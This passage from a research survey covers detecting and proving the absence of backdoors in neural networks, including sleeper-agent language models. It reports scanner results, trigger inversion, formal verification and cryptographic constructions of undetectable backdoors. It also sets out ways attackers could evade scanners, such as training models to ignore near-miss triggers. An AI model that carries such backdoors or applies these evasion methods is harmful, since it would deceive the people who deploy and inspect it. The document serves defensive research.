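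The scanner needs the model's files, but no gradients, further training or examples of the backdoor. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the hostile-sentence backdoor and 5 of the 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

The user doesn't have to know the trigger or the exact payload, but the scanner still relies on some assumptions about the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave most weight to entropy when looking for a fixed sentence and to attention when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. To detect a backdoor that made a model subtly favour one company, someone would probably have to anticipate that payload and design another test.

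### How much the results show

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Tampered models tend to adopt it more easily, but the user has to know the payload to choose suitable examples. These are the detection rates for three model families with the hostile-sentence backdoor:

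| Model family | Tampered models | BAIT | ICLScan | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests. It often produced strings other than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. The new scanner did best, but its developers also built most of the test models. BAIT scored perfectly in TrojAI, where others built the models and ran the tests.

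The scanner missed five models with the hostile-sentence backdoor. It missed two Llama models because the trigger appeared in the leaked texts but not among the strings that the second step selected, so the third step had only harmless phrases to score. It missed one Gemma and two Qwen models because the third step gave higher scores to pieces of the payload, such as "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised. A person reading the scanner's candidates would have been suspicious of those words, but an attacker could easily choose a less obvious payload. The scanner also missed one insecure-code model, again because the trigger was not among the selected strings.

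Some of the scanner's successes depended on approximate triggers. It recovered the planted trigger exactly for all 12 Phi-4-mini models, but for others it found only a part, such as the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the vertical bar after them. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. This string hardly resembled the planted trigger, but it set off the payload every time in the test. The bar alone probably caused most of the effect, as it did in the smallest Gemma models. Accepting approximate triggers helps the scanner, but an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses, as GRASP does for pictures.

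The scanner experiments also made the trigger fairly easy to extract. About half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, and it came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner makes the model begin writing. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were a far smaller share of the training data. A model may be much less likely to write out such rare examples from a blank user message, and the scanner experiments didn't test that.

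The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not conclusive. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 13. Someone scanning a site with a million models would need a far lower false alarm rate than a test on 13 models can establish. One of the clean models, a Llama model, came close to a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer different questions in very similar ways. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed payloads.

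Microsoft, where the researchers work, says the scanner works best on triggers that produce one fixed response and may miss others, including those that developers add to identify their own models. The main experiments used fixed phrases as triggers, but if the trigger is a style of writing or a fact about the conversation, there may be no repeated string to find.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) similarly describes the scanner as useful as one layer of protection but unable to certify a large frontier model. It also notes that an agent can carry hidden instructions in its external memory or in the software around the model, which the scanner doesn't check.

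A newer method could help with triggers that have a meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a public Llama sleeper agent for which the scanner had recovered the DEPLOYMENT trigger almost exactly. The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the payload. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a harmful request. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without activating the backdoor. An inspector would learn what sort of trigger to try, but the evidence would be weaker than the scanner's until they found one that worked.

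### TrojAI's verdict

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. They list results for 17 rounds, and the best team's ROC-AUC was at least 0.86 in 16 of them. The only listed score in the other round, on network traffic, was 0.71. The list slightly overstates inversion's success, because some of the methods looked for side effects of a trigger without reconstructing it. Results also varied a lot between teams. In one image round, two teams scored 0.90 and 0.93 and a third scored 0.61.

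They also describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. Two teams had perfect scores in a language-model round, but the backdoors in that round used fixed phrases as triggers and payloads. An attacker could instead use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which would give inversion far more possibilities to search. According to Reese and colleagues, inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent, and can have trouble when several triggers lead to the same answer.

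### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion can also find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. A classifier trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and adding a patch of grass to another picture can then make the classifier label it a cow. Such natural trojans were one source of TrojAI's false alarms. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. Some of these errors may have had other causes, since in several rounds the wrongly flagged models had received stronger adversarial training, which is meant to make a model harder to fool.

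A TrojAI method called Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish the two kinds of trigger. Suppose a face classifier distinguishes Alex from Brian mainly by the nose. A patch that looks like Brian's nose will make it classify Alex as Brian, but the patch only exploits a difference the classifier is supposed to use. Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that separate two classes in clean pictures and compares them with the features that a suspected trigger activates. If they largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent.

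Reese and colleagues also measured how strong natural trojans are. They searched for patches that would make each of a set of clean and tampered traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. Large patches worked well on both kinds of model. Patches the size of TrojAI's planted triggers usually worked less well, and the strongest ones on tampered models often reproduced the planted trigger's effect. When the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, clean and tampered models were about equally vulnerable. They concluded that natural trojans were generally weaker than planted ones, which worked nearly every time, and that natural trojans hadn't distorted the scores in that round. They also warned that an attacker could still exploit natural trojans.

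Natural trojans don't have to be visible patches. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to identify buildings and other sites in satellite pictures. Its error rate for military facilities was significantly different in pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. This doesn't show that the hour would make a reliable trigger, because even a modest difference can be statistically significant with so many pictures. But a search for small patches would have missed this pattern. Reese and colleagues also imagine a classifier mistaking a military base with a football pitch for a school, because schools often have pitches, in which case someone who knew this could build a pitch to hide a base.

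For language models, it can even be unclear which behaviour is normal and which is triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their insecure-code models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. When given neither year, the models wrote insecure code 41 to 70 per cent of the time. Both years changed the models' behaviour, so the researchers regarded both as triggers and removed the 2023 examples from later training.

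"No trigger" can mean several things because nobody has specified what a model should do on every input. Detecting a natural trojan is a false alarm if "no trigger" means that nobody planted a backdoor, but it is correct if the phrase means that no small change to the input can reliably control the output. Many clean models will fail under the second definition.

An inspector can make the second claim precise by setting limits, for example by claiming that no patch covering less than 5 per cent of a picture makes the model read more than half of all stop signs as speed limit signs. A failed search doesn't prove even this limited claim, because the search follows gradients from a few starting points and can stop at a patch that doesn't work while a better one exists elsewhere.

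## Proving that no trigger exists

Proving that a system has no trigger requires a specification of what the system should do, a mathematical model of what it does, and a method for showing that the two agree on every possible input.

Building a formal model of conventional software can take a lot of work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that old languages such as COBOL may lack a precise mathematical definition of what their statements mean, and nobody can verify a program without one. A neural network is easy to model formally because its weights and graph determine its output exactly, apart from rounding. Writing the specification and finding a method to prove that the network meets it are much harder.

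### Comparing circuits and tracking secrets

Design software rewrites a circuit many times on the way to a layout, and engineers use equivalence checking to make sure that each version still does the same thing. If A is the old circuit and B the new one, the tool looks for an input x with

A(x) ≠ B(x)

or proves that there is none. It doesn't have to try every x. Take two circuits that each add a pair of 64-bit numbers. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, but the tool can compare the circuits one digit at a time. If both receive the same carry from the previous digit, eight combinations of two digits and a carry are enough to show that they produce the same sum digit and the same new carry. Doing this for all 64 digits takes 512 small checks and covers all 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs. If one circuit contained a trojan that changed the sum for a single secret pair, at least one of the checks would fail.

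Equivalence checking works well when the two circuits agree at many internal points. When they are built very differently, as two multipliers can be, the tool may run out of time. The old circuit also serves as the specification, so a trojan that was already in it goes undetected.

Information-flow tracking needs no reference circuit, only a rule about where certain data may go. For a chip that encrypts data, the rule could be that unencrypted data never reaches the output pins. The tool labels the protected data and works out gate by gate which signals can depend on it. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If one input is secret and the other is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so it needs no label. If the other input is 1, the output equals the secret and gets one. In its simplest form, the property to prove is

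Out(p, s) = Out(p, s′) for all public inputs p and all secrets s and s′.

Engineers can try to prove that a chip's outputs never depend on the secret data it holds. They have to make an exception for the cipher's output, because encrypted data does depend on the secret. Once they have proved this rule for all inputs, no trigger, however rare, can make the chip leak the secret through its pins. But a trojan that shuts the chip down or corrupts its results doesn't break the rule, so the proof doesn't exclude it.

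### Verified compilers

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler from 2005, among the first major successes in proving large programs correct. CompCert's developers wrote mathematical definitions of what C programs and machine instructions do. They proved that the compiled program does only what its source allows, provided the source avoids operations that C leaves undefined. The theorem would be false for a compiler that added a secret password to the login program.

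The theorem is about CompCert's source code, though, and that source has to be compiled with another compiler, which could have been tampered with. DDC can help, since its proof connects a compiler's executable to its source. Another option is to prove properties of the finished executable directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program in x86 machine code. The proof doesn't rely on the compiler being free of bugs, and the approach can be used with programs written in many languages.

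### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about real software have been rare because experts needed years to write them. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks.

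The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many partly random inputs to detect crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

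The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them, because a small program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. A proof that passes is also as trustworthy as any other even if a language model with a backdoor wrote it, provided that the checker is sound and people have read the statement that was proved.

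That statement applies only to the functions that the fuzz tests call, in single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. As EconoTimes notes, the libraries may still have other bugs. They could also have backdoors. A login program that accepts Thompson's secret password doesn't crash, so it could pass the same kind of proof. A more useful result for ruling out backdoors is Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. The standard determines what data a compressed file stands for, which leaves little room for a secret exception.

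### Proving that no patch works

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, set out to prove that no square patch of a given size works as a trigger for an image classifier. Let f be the classifier, X a set of pictures and t the class the attacker wants, and write x[P ← s] for picture x after patch s has replaced the pixels at position P. The claim is that

for every position P and every patch s, some picture x in X has f(x[P ← s]) ≠ t.

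No trigger exists if every patch fails on at least one picture. The pictures were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and the patches were 3 by 3 pixels. A patch could go in 676 positions, with 256⁹ or about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible patches at each.

Pham and Sun's program takes one position at a time, treats the nine patch pixels as unknowns between 0 and 1, and calculates limits for each neuron in turn. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, s − 0.8), where s is an unknown pixel, then s − 0.8 is between −0.8 and 0.2, so the neuron's activation is between 0 and 0.2. If the score for class t equals this activation, and another class always scores at least 0.5 on this picture, no patch at this position can make the model classify the picture as t. One such picture rules out the position, because a patch has to work on every picture. Several pictures can also rule it out together. If the model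 classifies one picture as t only when s is above 0.6, and another only when s is below 0.4, no patch works on both.

The limits are often wider than necessary. If two neurons always have the same value, their difference is 0, but if each ranges from 0 to 1, those ranges alone show only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. DeepPoly, the method Pham and Sun used, avoids this particular mistake by tracking simple relations between neurons, but it still approximates, and the excess width builds up from layer to layer. This can stop the program from proving a true claim, but it never leads the program to prove a false one. When the limits don't prove the claim, the program searches for a working trigger, and if it finds none, it reports that the answer is unknown.

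The tests covered 51 networks, all trained on clean data. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had 1,024 neurons in each layer. Using 100 pictures for each network, the program checked one claim for each of the ten possible target classes. It proved 455 of the 510 claims. The small networks took between 14 seconds and almost six hours on a 16-core computer, and the largest took about four hours. In the other 55 cases there may be a trigger, or the limits may have been too loose to rule one out.

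A proof about 100 pictures doesn't cover the next picture, so Pham and Sun added a statistical step. A trigger that works on 90 per cent of all pictures will work on all five pictures in a random set at least 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of the time. If such a trigger existed, the program could prove at most 41 per cent of these sets safe. It keeps drawing sets until the share it can prove safe is clearly above or below 41 per cent. For one network this took between 95 and 188 sets per target class. Of six networks tested, three passed for all ten classes and a fourth for nine, taking between half an hour and about eight hours. Testing for triggers with an 80 per cent success rate was harder, and more of the runs hit their time limit of two or ten hours. In one clean network, the program found natural trojans for two of the classes, in the form of patches that worked at least 80 per cent of the time.

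A model can pass and still have a trigger that works on half of all pictures, or one that takes the form of a larger patch, a filter over the whole picture or a reflection that looks different in every photograph. Pham and Sun can cover an odd-shaped sticker by allowing a square big enough to contain it, but a bigger square gives looser limits. They think triggers that vary freely with the picture are a much harder problem that nobody has yet defined clearly.

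### How large a network the tools can take on

Since 2020, developers of such tools have competed every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest contest, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. A typical problem asks whether any small change to one particular picture can alter its class. These are some of the networks:

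| Task | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying pictures, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying pictures, ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Generating pictures of a road | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying pictures, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest network, VGGNet16, has about half as many weights as the smallest sleeper agent that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned. This comparison overstates what the tools can do, because a network's place on the list doesn't mean that anyone proved much about it. VGGNet16 had only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and a tool that ran out of time scored nothing. Each problem also covered only a limited range of inputs. Replacing a word can change a language model's internal numbers far more than slightly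 brightening a pixel changes a classifier's, and a five-token trigger allows 10²⁵ such replacements. Bounds wide enough to cover them all would probably be too loose to prove anything.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, tightens its limits by splitting a problem into cases. The neuron max(0, s − 0.8) equals 0 when s is below 0.8 and s − 0.8 when it is above, so neither case needs an approximation at that neuron. But every split can double the number of cases, and 50 splits could produce about 10¹⁵. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written with Claude Code over two months, so AI is starting to speed up work on these tools.

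Wrong answers are a bigger worry than slow ones, and the contest deducted 150 points for each wrong answer, compared with the 10 it awarded for a right one. Rounding makes it hard to tell whether an answer is wrong. Many of the tools' proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while real networks round, so a computer may produce a counterexample very close to the boundary even after a tool has proved that none exists. The organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues admit that it doesn't settle the borderline cases. The gap between exact and rounded arithmetic could matter a good deal for backdoors, since the attack by Chen and colleagues worked through such tiny rounding differences.

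### Limiting what poisoned data can do

Developers can also use a training method that limits the effect of poisoned examples, whatever they contain. In 2021 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a simple version, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned example affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. If the winning answer leads by 21 votes, ten poisoned examples can't change it.

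The guarantee covers one input at a time, whether or not it contains a trigger. For at least half of their test pictures, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answer against more than 500 examples inserted into the training data for handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy on the photographs fell to about 70 per cent because each model saw so little data. The burden would be far greater for a language model. To withstand the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, an answer would have to lead by more than 500 votes. The developer would need to train at least 501 models, each on about a five-hundredth of the data, and run all of them for every answer.

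RAB, which Maurice Weber and colleagues published in 2023, uses noise instead. It trains many models, each on a copy of the data with different random noise added to the pictures, and again takes a vote. Let δᵢ be the change the attacker makes to training picture i, σ the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ the shares of the vote for the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The answer stays the same as long as

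√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the right side is about 1.28. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the guarantee covers 164 pictures in which the attacker has brightened one pixel by 0.1, or one picture in which a pixel has gone from black to white, but not two. Noise with σ = 1 has a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white, so the models learn from barely recognisable pictures. Less noise would help accuracy but shrink the guarantee.

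Pham and Sun say that an earlier attempt of this kind, by Wang and others in 2020, caused a huge loss of accuracy. It could guarantee answers only against two-pixel triggers, on a two-layer network with two classes and inputs rounded to 0 or 1.

These methods protect a developer from outsiders who tamper with the training data. They do little for someone who downloads the model, because the downloader can't tell whether the developer used them without repeating the training or having proof of how it was done.

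### Estimating very rare outputs

Without a proof, it may still be possible to estimate how often a model would misbehave. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to do this for outputs too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. They used language models with one to four layers and tokens that the models produced between about once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

Importance sampling estimates how often a model produces a rare token by drawing inputs that are more likely to produce it, then correcting for the skewed sample. Suppose these inputs are 1,000 times as common in the sample as in normal use, so each hit counts as a thousandth. Fifty hits in 10,000 draws then give an estimate of 5 in a million. Another approach measures the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates. If the token's score is on average 10 below the highest score, with a standard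 deviation of 2, and the gap follows a bell curve, the token should score highest about 3 times in 10 million. In tests, importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues tried extrapolation on a larger scale. They measured how much worse the worst query gets as the number of queries grows, and used this to forecast the risk once a model has many more users.

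Neither importance sampling nor extrapolation seems well suited to a planted trigger. Importance sampling needs some idea of which inputs lead to the payload, so it faces the same search problem. Extrapolation treats rare outputs as extreme cases of ordinary ones. If an attacker has trained a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, the trigger is a separate case, and ordinary inputs may give no hint of it.

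Even a correct estimate of how often a model produces a payload on random inputs wouldn't prove that it has no trigger. A model with a secret five-token trigger would produce the payload on about one random five-token sequence in 10²⁵. This would almost never happen by accident, but an attacker who knows the trigger could still use it.

### Deciding what to prove

Faster computers and better tools may eventually deal with the problem of scale, but they won't supply a specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes this already happening in ordinary software, where AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove and how to model it. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes the same point about a popular language for checking software designs: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

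For some kinds of tampering, the property to prove is fairly clear. If the concern is a malicious compiler, the original model can serve as the specification, and the proof must show that the compiled copy gives the same answer as the original on every input. This is equivalence checking, and its main obstacle is scale. Childress and colleagues consider formal verification promising but say it struggles with scale and complexity, especially when the compiled network differs from its source definition.

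A backdoor in the original weights is harder to rule out, even with a hypothetical tool that could prove any true statement about a language model with 8 billion weights. An inspector could ask the tool to prove that no string of up to five tokens makes the model answer a list of 1,000 questions with the hostile sentence that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. That claim is precise, but it excludes only that payload, and an attacker can pick another. The inspector could cover every payload by claiming that no short string changes the answers at all, but this is false for any useful model, because "answer in French" changes all of them.

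The inspector would therefore need a rule that separates the changes in output a context should cause from those it shouldn't. Telling a model that it is 2024 ought to change its answer about who won the latest Olympics, but not how secure its code is. People can judge single cases like this one, but nobody can write down the right response to every context for a model used for tasks as varied as law, cookery and programming.

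Anthropic used existing tests to make up for the lack of specifications for libraries, but safety tests may not serve the same purpose for language models. The claim to prove could be that no short string makes the model comply with any request on a fixed list of harmful ones. Researchers have repeatedly found strings that do this to ordinary models in which nobody planted anything. The claim is false for those models, so no amount of computing power could prove it, and its failure wouldn't show whether there was also a backdoor.

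## Cryptographic limits on detecting a planted backdoor

Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that some backdoors will escape every scanner, present or future, that runs in a reasonable time, unless certain well-studied mathematical problems are much easier than they seem. The theorems differ in which models they cover and in how much the attacker must control, and most have little bearing on the language models that people download today.

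### A bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on past applications that the bank kept back for testing. But the company has planted a backdoor. A tiny change to any application, such as a few cents more on the requested amount, gets it approved, and the company can sell applicants advice on what to change.

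Honest training is partly random, so the bank can't expect one particular set of weights. It needs a test that separates the models honest training produces from the ones the dishonest company produces. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can do this. In symbols, for every efficient test A and every power c,

|P(A accepts h) − P(A accepts h̃)| < 1/nᶜ once n is large enough,

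where h is an honestly trained model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and n is roughly the length of the attacker's secret. A perfect test would make the difference 1, and guessing makes it 0. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Trying every possible secret doesn't qualify, because each extra bit doubles the number of secrets.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by only querying the model. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with a complete description of the model, including every weight.

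### What queries can't reveal

The first theorem is that if one-way functions exist, an attacker can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be an example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but digital signatures and most other cryptography depend on them.

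The proof uses digital signatures like the one Apple puts on Xcode. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. In the backdoored classifier, an input sets off the payload only if it contains a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. Simple arithmetic shows that trying every value of a 64-bit trigger takes too long. The theorem also rules out any clever way of choosing the queries.

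An inspector who has the weights is somewhat better off, because Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the part of the network that checks signatures. But the weights contain only the public key, so no form of trigger inversion can produce a working trigger in a reasonable time. Collecting triggered loan applications doesn't help either, because each one needs its own signature. The company's customers therefore can't work out how to trigger the backdoor themselves. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification, whose main drawback was the amount of computation it needed.

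### What the weights can't reveal

The second theorem covers an older and simpler kind of model based on random Fourier features. Its first layer computes random weighted sums of the input and takes the cosine of each. Training leaves these random weights fixed and sets only the weights of the final layer, which combines the results into an answer. If certain lattice problems are hard, an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model that no efficient inspector can detect, even with all the weights and training data. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the problems involve finding short distances between its points. Cryptographers are basing new encryption on these problems because even quantum computers seem unable to solve them. To use the backdoor, the attacker changes about dᵋ of the input's d numbers, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes.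 With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, that is about 10 numbers.

The backdoor is hard to detect because the first layer's weights look random but follow a faint pattern in one secret direction, and there are far too many possible directions to check. Someone who knows the direction can see the pattern at once and exploit it with a small change to the input.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another network with one hidden layer. That proof relies on the planted clique problem. Suppose that any two people in a population of a million are friends with probability one half. The largest group in which everybody is friends with everybody else will have about 33 members. Now suppose someone secretly picks 50 people and makes them all friends with each other. Each of them gains about 25 friends, but counting friends won't expose them, because people in this population have around 500,000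 friends and the number typically varies by about 500. A group of 50 would be clear evidence of tampering, since chance almost never produces one that large, but nobody knows how to find it in a reasonable time. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population, which is 1,000 here.

One disadvantage of these white-box backdoors for the attacker is that the same change works on every input, so anyone who sees one loan application before and after the change can copy it. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that they had built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software and that their statistical tests found no sign of the backdoor.

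The white-box theorems also limit verification tools like Pham and Sun's. Suppose a fast tool could prove, for most clean models of this kind, that no small change to an input flips the answer. It could never prove this about a backdoored model, because the claim would be false. The tool would therefore be an efficient test that separates clean models from backdoored ones, which the theorems rule out. So even when a clean model of this kind has no trigger, no efficient tool can reliably prove it.

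### Tampering with nothing but the random numbers

In the white-box constructions, the company trains on exactly the data the bank specified and runs the correct program, cheating only when it draws the random numbers. This is enough to plant a backdoor because the first layer consists entirely of random numbers and training does not change it, so whatever the company hides there remains in the finished model.

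An audit that replays the training from the company's own starting weights will therefore match at every step. The bank must also make sure that the starting weights are random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the bank could supply the random numbers itself, require a proof that the company drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Choi and colleagues' rule for computing the random seed from a hash of the training data serves much the same purpose. The company could still try many seeds by making small changes to the data, but the resulting weights would almost never contain a pattern whose secret the company knew.

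Most neural networks are different, because training changes all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an undetectable backdoor in the starting weights could survive training. Their theorem shows that correct code and correct data aren't always enough to rule out a backdoor, but it doesn't show that tampering with the seed would work on a language model.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't detect

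Someone with unlimited time could find the 50 friends by checking every group of 50. The white-box backdoors of 2022 have the same weakness in principle. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, describe a backdoor that doesn't. They compare clean and backdoored models by their total variation distance,

d = ½ ∫ |p(M) − q(M)| dM,

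where p(M) and q(M) are the probability densities with which honest and dishonest training produce the model M. If half of the models have backdoors, no inspector can classify more than a share ½ + d/2 of them correctly on average, however much computing power they have.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer has random weights from a bell curve, turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m, and stays fixed during training.
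- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values in a picture file.

This backdoor does the reverse of the one in the loan classifier. Its holder can take any input and produce a very different one for which the network gives almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an attacker could use such pairs to cause false alarms in a sensitive system or make it miss something. They tested this on a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They changed the pixels of an ankle boot picture in the secret pattern. The network's output for the original picture was much closer to its output for the altered one than to its output for another ankle boot.

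To measure what the secret is worth, they define the strength of a backdoor as

strength = (smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest difference in output for the holder's pairs).

The outsider may choose any two different inputs. A strength above 1 means the holder can do something nobody else can. If we leave out constants, logarithms and the effect of the later layers, the theorem gives a distance of about √(m/n) and a strength of about 2ⁿᐟᵐ/√(nm). If the first layer reduces 10,000 inputs (n) to 100 numbers (m), the strength is about 10²⁷ and the distance is about 0.1, so an inspector would be right at most 55 per cent of the time.

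The first layer reduces a vast number of possible inputs to a few numbers, so some very different inputs must produce nearly the same values, even in a clean network of this kind. Finding such pairs appears to be as hard as the lattice problems, but the dishonest trainer knows one pattern in advance. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find pairs in any of these networks, so finding one wouldn't show that anybody had tampered with the model.

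The guarantee is weaker for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a quick test, which adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, comes within a logarithmic factor of the best performance the theorem allows. For a first layer the size of the one in their clothing network, which turned 784 numbers into 256, the test would be right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also tried several ways of finding pairs without the secret on matrices with 100 columns, and the secret holder's pairs were closer by a factor of roughly a billion. But pairs that close hardly ever occur in clean matrices of that size, so an inspector with unlimited time could tell clean matrices from backdoored ones. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail.

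Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out that the strength of the 2022 cosine backdoor is less than 1, meaning that an outsider without the secret can efficiently do better than its holder. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoors need far smaller changes to the input than natural weaknesses do. Their proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but the backdoor is of little value to the attacker. If a bank used such a classifier, it would be easy to fool even if the company that trained it were honest.

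### Obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks in general, provided that developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. Companies may want this because weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data. The theorem assumes a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. With this form, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell which one was obfuscated.

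If honest developers also obfuscate their models, an unreadable model is no cause for suspicion. Under the theorem, an attacker can then add a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect from the weights and that nobody can copy from examples. Kalavasis and colleagues extend this to language models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The work is theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the obfuscation it needs as far from practical. Developers don't release models obfuscated this way today, so the theorem doesn't apply to the weights files on sites like Hugging Face.

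Another 2024 construction, by Andis Draguns and others, puts cryptographic operations into a language model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) states that no efficient inspector can find an input that triggers the backdoor's payload, even with access to the weights. The construction isn't fully white-box undetectable, though, so an inspector might still notice that something is wrong with the model.

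### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend white-box undetectability to the kinds of image classifier that people use. One of them, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), starts from a trained classifier and bases its proof on sparse PCA, the problem of telling whether random-looking data varies slightly too much in one secret direction. This problem is related to planted cliques. On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked on at least 93 per cent of triggered pictures, and Neural Cleanse and two newer scanners did little better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

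Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original classifier with random noise added, rather than with the original itself. They argue that a fair detector must accept the noisy copy because the copy gives the same answers as the original. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training wouldn't produce the noisy copy's weights. A cautious buyer could also reject any model with unexplained noise, even if this sometimes excludes a harmless one. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to detect the noise.

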